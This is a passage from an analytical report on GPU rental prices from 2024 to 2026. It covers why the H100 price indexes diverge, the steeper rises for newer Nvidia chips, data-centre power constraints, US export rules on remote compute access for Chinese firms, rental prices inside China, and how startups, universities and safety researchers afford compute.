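| April to June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20 to $2.50 |
| October to December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
| April to June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00 to $2.70 |

The composite index averages prices from many clouds and marketplaces, with extra weight for hyperscalers, and also draws on a survey of contracts. The contract column leaves out the cheapest 25% and the most expensive 25% of the market.

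By October 2025 the middle of the contract range had fallen to $1.70, 43 per cent below its level in late 2023. It then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). From February, customers could no longer find H100s to rent on demand (by the hour, without a contract) because those who had them would not give them up. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6 per cent in a month.

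Contract renewal terms changed in the same direction. In November 2025 CoreWeave's customers were renewing H100 contracts at 5 per cent below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*. Early in 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers renewing at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress of Nvidia told analysts that some customers had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate to renew multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

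Renewals cost at most twice the original rate, and probably less in most cases. A two-year contract that ended in October 2026 began in late 2024, when one-year contracts cost about $2.00 an hour. Doubling that would give $4.00, far more than the $2.74 that neocloud customers were typically paying. A renewal at $2.74 would be a 37 per cent rise.

### Why the price measures disagree

Three measures of the H100's price diverged in the first quarter of 2026. One-year contract prices rose by about a third between January and March, while SemiAnalysis' composite index hardly changed. Prices collected by Ornn Data, another index publisher, fell at one point to about 23 per cent below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report.

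Contract length explains much of this. SemiAnalysis points out that providers usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for months. When demand rises, they run out of chips first and may not raise the advertised price until later, so an index that relies on these prices can stay flat during a severe shortage. Contract prices react sooner because providers and customers negotiate them privately, but outsiders can learn them only by asking. Spot prices, which apply to short rentals of whatever is available, can fall even when contracts are getting more expensive, because someone who needs 64 linked H100s for a year cannot use odd hours on scattered machines.

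SemiAnalysis also sells pricing data and arranges some rentals itself, which gives it good information but also an interest in an active market.

In mid-October, the $2.74 index was well below the median advertised price of $3.53. EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of either figure, but it describes the methods. The index is based on completed rentals at neoclouds and gives large rentals more weight. The median covers 36 on-demand listings from 34 providers and counts every listing equally.

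An invented example shows how both can be correct. One large provider rents out 900 hours at $2.50, and two small ones rent out 50 hours each at $3.50 and $4.00. The median listing is $3.50, but the average hour costs $2.63. A customer who can rent from the large provider pays much less than the median listing. At the real October prices, eight H100s for a month would cost about $16,000 at $2.74 an hour or $20,600 at $3.53.

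### Newer chips rose faster

Ornn's prices for the H200 and B200 rose sharply from the spring. Tunguz reported the B200's price in March and April, along with its premium over the H200, from which the first two H200 figures follow. The June range comes from FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), a price forecast, and the October figure from Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?*

| Date in 2026 | H200, per hour | B200, per hour |
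|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Mid-June | $3.47 to $3.78 | no figure |
| 20 October | no figure | $8.77 |

Reports of how much rents rose differ, even though they use the same data. Asianet Newsable, citing Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. The Russian report gives 143, 111 and 54 per cent for the same chips, and 9 per cent for the A100. Its figures may come from a different chart, because Asianet Newsable gives 9 to 143 per cent as the range by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation would predict. In both reports, rents for the H200 and B200 more than doubled, and rents for the H100 rose by at least a third.

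Advertised prices follow a similar pattern over a longer period. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median price for the newest group of chips (Nvidia's B200, B300 and RTX 5090 and AMD's MI300X) rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of that increase comes from comparing different chips, because only the MI300X was widely available in October 2024. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became cheaper.

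Large providers raised their prices too. CoreWeave raised its rates by 20 per cent and extended its minimum contract to three years, according to daily.dev's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*. Around July, according to the newsletter ARPU, Amazon charged 20 per cent more for its most powerful Nvidia machines when customers booked them through Capacity Blocks, the short reservations it introduced during the H100 shortage. SemiAnalysis had already seen customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on the spot market.

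Owners may earn less than these prices suggest. Tunguz estimated from SpaceX's filings that the company had negotiated $5.27 per chip-hour for renting out its accelerators but took in only $2.44, or 46 per cent of the negotiated price. Many chips may have been idle, or customers may not yet have started paying for them. He derived both numbers indirectly, so the gap is only approximate.

### Why old chips gained value

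Accountants often spread the cost of an accelerator evenly over six years, so a $30,000 chip loses $5,000 of book value each year. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to fall too, because Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

That reasoning assumes customers can get the newer chip. If a new chip does three times as much work as an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour, a customer who can use either would pay at most $1.50 an hour for the H100. If a shortage pushes the new chip's price to $9, that maximum doubles to $3.

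Older chips also remain useful. According to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, companies train models on the newest chips for about a year and then use those chips to answer users' requests. Kress said in November 2025 that A100s Nvidia had shipped six years earlier were still fully used. SemiAnalysis found that for some training work, the H100 still offered the best performance for its price.

Tighter credit, a shortage of new chips and more demand from AI services could each have raised rental prices for compute in 2026. The Russian report says the published price data cannot separate these causes, but other evidence helps to rank them.

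Growing demand is the best-supported explanation for why rents did not fall. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in one quarter as customers took up its coding tools. AI agents and image and video generators were also using far more computing time. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, so buyers were receiving many more chips, or at least much more powerful ones. This added supply would have lowered rents if demand had not grown even faster.

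A chip can earn as much as before even when AI services become cheaper. Kress said that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. A chip would have to process about 2.5 times as many tokens per hour to earn the same amount. Better software and newer models can make that possible, and lower prices encourage people to use more tokens.

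Tunguz noticed that jumps in the B200's price tended to coincide with the release of major AI models. This is weaker evidence, since AI companies release models so often that some jumps would coincide with a release by chance.

The shortage of new chips made prices rise more steeply. In early 2026 a customer who wanted a new Blackwell cluster had to wait until June or July, and others had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. Memory prices had gone up so much that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud operators then delayed or cancelled projects because they no longer expected an adequate return, which kept more capacity off the rental market.

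A lack of credit is unlikely to have caused much of the increase in rents up to October. It could raise rents, because a company that cannot borrow to buy chips has to rent them, and a neocloud that cannot borrow has fewer to offer. Investors did become more nervous about indebted neoclouds, whose shares fell heavily in the autumn. But many of Nvidia's data-centre customers other than hyperscalers depend on loans, which some get with Nvidia's help, and sales to this group almost tripled in a year, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion a quarter.

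Old chips could still lose value. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) argues that H100 rents would be much lower without the coding agents that took off in 2026, and that nobody knows whether equally popular uses will keep appearing. FutureSearch expected newer chips to push down the H200's price by January 2027. Meta had also talked of renting out some of its compute, which the technology critic Ed Zitron took as a sign that it had built too much, according to ARPU. Rising rents are evidence against a general glut in 2026, but one company can still have more chips than it needs.

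### Chips that are waiting for power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked data centres ready for them. Yet a few months later the big cloud companies told TSMC's C.C. Wei that chips were the bottleneck, not power. A company with dozens of sites can have both problems if chips arrive before the building is ready at one site and after it is ready at another.

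Delays in opening a data centre are expensive because the chips cost so much. SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If a site that size opens six months late, its owner loses about 210 million GPU-hours, worth $840 million at a hypothetical $4 an hour. The chips also lose six months of their useful life unless the owner can place them elsewhere. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late finishing a data centre.

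Besides the long wait for a grid connection, a site needs large transformers to bring the voltage down. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put their average delivery time at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Some companies take over former mining sites or install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, but SemiAnalysis found that AI demand was pushing up turbine prices.

Older data centres often cannot support the new machines. At 48,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, a rack of 72 GB300s needs about 150 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Data centres in China are moving from racks of 7 to 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled racks of 20, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* by Shanghai Metals Market, a company that reports on commodity prices. The company considers slow grid construction a key constraint in China too.

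Local opposition to data centres is growing in the United States. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The measures restrict new construction, so they will mostly affect compute planned for later years. Developers can build in places with fewer objections, but those places do not always have power available.

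### What Chinese companies may buy and rent

The United States has long banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 it also banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting the chips. Chinese companies began to rent chips in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

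A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already owns.

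The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,832 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same H100 figure. Renting 750 H100s at $2.74 an hour costs about $18 million a year, so the limit allows ordinary business use but not training a leading model.

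National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume the worst. Operators who already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

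The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It formally ends the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide but which the government never enforced.

It is uncertain whether the new rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The House has passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

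Sellers have already gone further than the rule requires. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. After the government announced the rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips warned neoclouds that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Some sellers were also looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*, which cites CNBC. Other customers may therefore get those chips sooner.

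China can still buy some older chips directly. The US government's January 2026 conditions allow licences for chips such as the H200, but shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The limit can therefore rise only while American customers keep buying the older chip. The seller must also show that the order will not take foundry capacity from chips for American users.

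Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no data-centre computing sales to China, though the company may still expect some. It made the same assumption in its forecast for the previous quarter and then shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Leaving these sales out protects the forecast against sudden policy changes in the United States or China.

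Chinese policy also limits sales. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding. These measures guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers but leave some Chinese users with slower chips.

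### Prices and chips inside China

The dollar prices below assume 7 yuan to the dollar. The H200 and A100 figures come from Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. The H100 figure comes from its *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000*, and the H20 figure from its *H100 rental bidding at 88,000*. All are from October 2026, and most are quotes, so final prices may differ.

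| Chip and contract | Yuan per eight-chip server per month | Yuan per chip-hour | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, five years | 132,000 | 22.92 | $3.27 |
| H100, five years | 84,000 | 14.58 | $2.08 |
| H20, one year | 43,000 | 7.47 | $1.07 |
| A100, average monthly price | 39,000 | 6.77 | $0.97 |

Renting an H100 cost no more in China than in the American market, which is surprising given the ban on its sale to China. The five-year contract length explains little of this, because a one-year contract cost 87,000 yuan a month, or about $2.16 an hour. One likely reason is that large Chinese companies could rent abroad. If so, prices inside China may rise now that the United States has restricted those rentals.

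The chips were also harder to find than prices alone show. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server to rent H100s for three months, and nobody could supply them. Another customer would accept 10 H200 servers instead of 16 H100 servers if they came quickly.

Huawei's chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Servers with its 910B rented for about 20,000 yuan a month on a four-year lease, while a large cluster of its newer 910C was offered at 66,000 yuan per server. Nvidia's H800 was priced at 69,000 yuan, so customers may be willing to pay nearly as much for the best Chinese chips as for an older Nvidia model.

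Manufacturing limits how many AI chips Huawei can supply. SMIC, its main foundry, cannot buy the EUV machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced nodes, and US rules keep the leading memory makers from selling HBM to China. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. That would still be fewer than the roughly one million Trainium2 chips Amazon received in 2025, and several large Chinese AI companies would have to share them.

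### Laboratories, startups and universities

The largest AI laboratories have the most secure access. They sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts (24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) or more, and often help design them. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents the cluster from a neocloud and provides it to the laboratory, which reassures the neocloud's lenders. A laboratory with a fixed price does not pay more when rents rise. SemiAnalysis found that laboratories were renewing contracts for their old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips never returned to the market for smaller customers.

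Startups mostly depend on contracts of one to three years. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. A startup that wanted 256 H100s at the March price of $2.35 per GPU-hour would have owed $5.3 million for a year, and providers typically asked for a quarter of that in advance. If the provider insisted on three years at the same price, a startup that might not survive that long would have owed $15.8 million, with about $4 million of it in advance.

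Universities have less money and usually cannot commit to spending it years ahead. A research group with $50,000 could rent eight H100s for 95 days at $2.74 an hour each, or for 74 days at the advertised price of $3.53. Most academics in the 2024 survey, however, had no cloud budget. The 2026 price rises hurt academics less than startups, because many academics use machines they already own, or A100s or gaming cards, whose rental prices rose less. But universities fell further behind the companies that could afford the newest chips.

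Some universities rent out their machines cheaply. One in northwestern China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, while a commercial platform charged 1.92.

Public programmes usually choose users by application instead of price. At October prices, renting as many H100s as Britain's Bristol supercomputer has accelerators would cost about $130 million a year. India's government said in 2025 that its programme had grown to 38,000 GPUs, available at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees, or 75 US cents, an hour. These schemes protect researchers from rising rents, but applicants may have to wait, and governments have to compete with other buyers for chips to expand them.

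AI safety researchers outside the large companies face similar limits. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering grants of up to £1 million, along with cloud credits from Amazon. If a team spent an entire £1 million grant, about $1.3 million, renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would get about 474,000 hours, or 54 chips for a year. Meta used 1.46 million H100-hours to train its smallest Llama 3.1 model and 30.8 million to train the largest. The grant would cover about a third of the smallest model's training and leave nothing for salaries, but it would be enough for many experiments on models that companies have already released.
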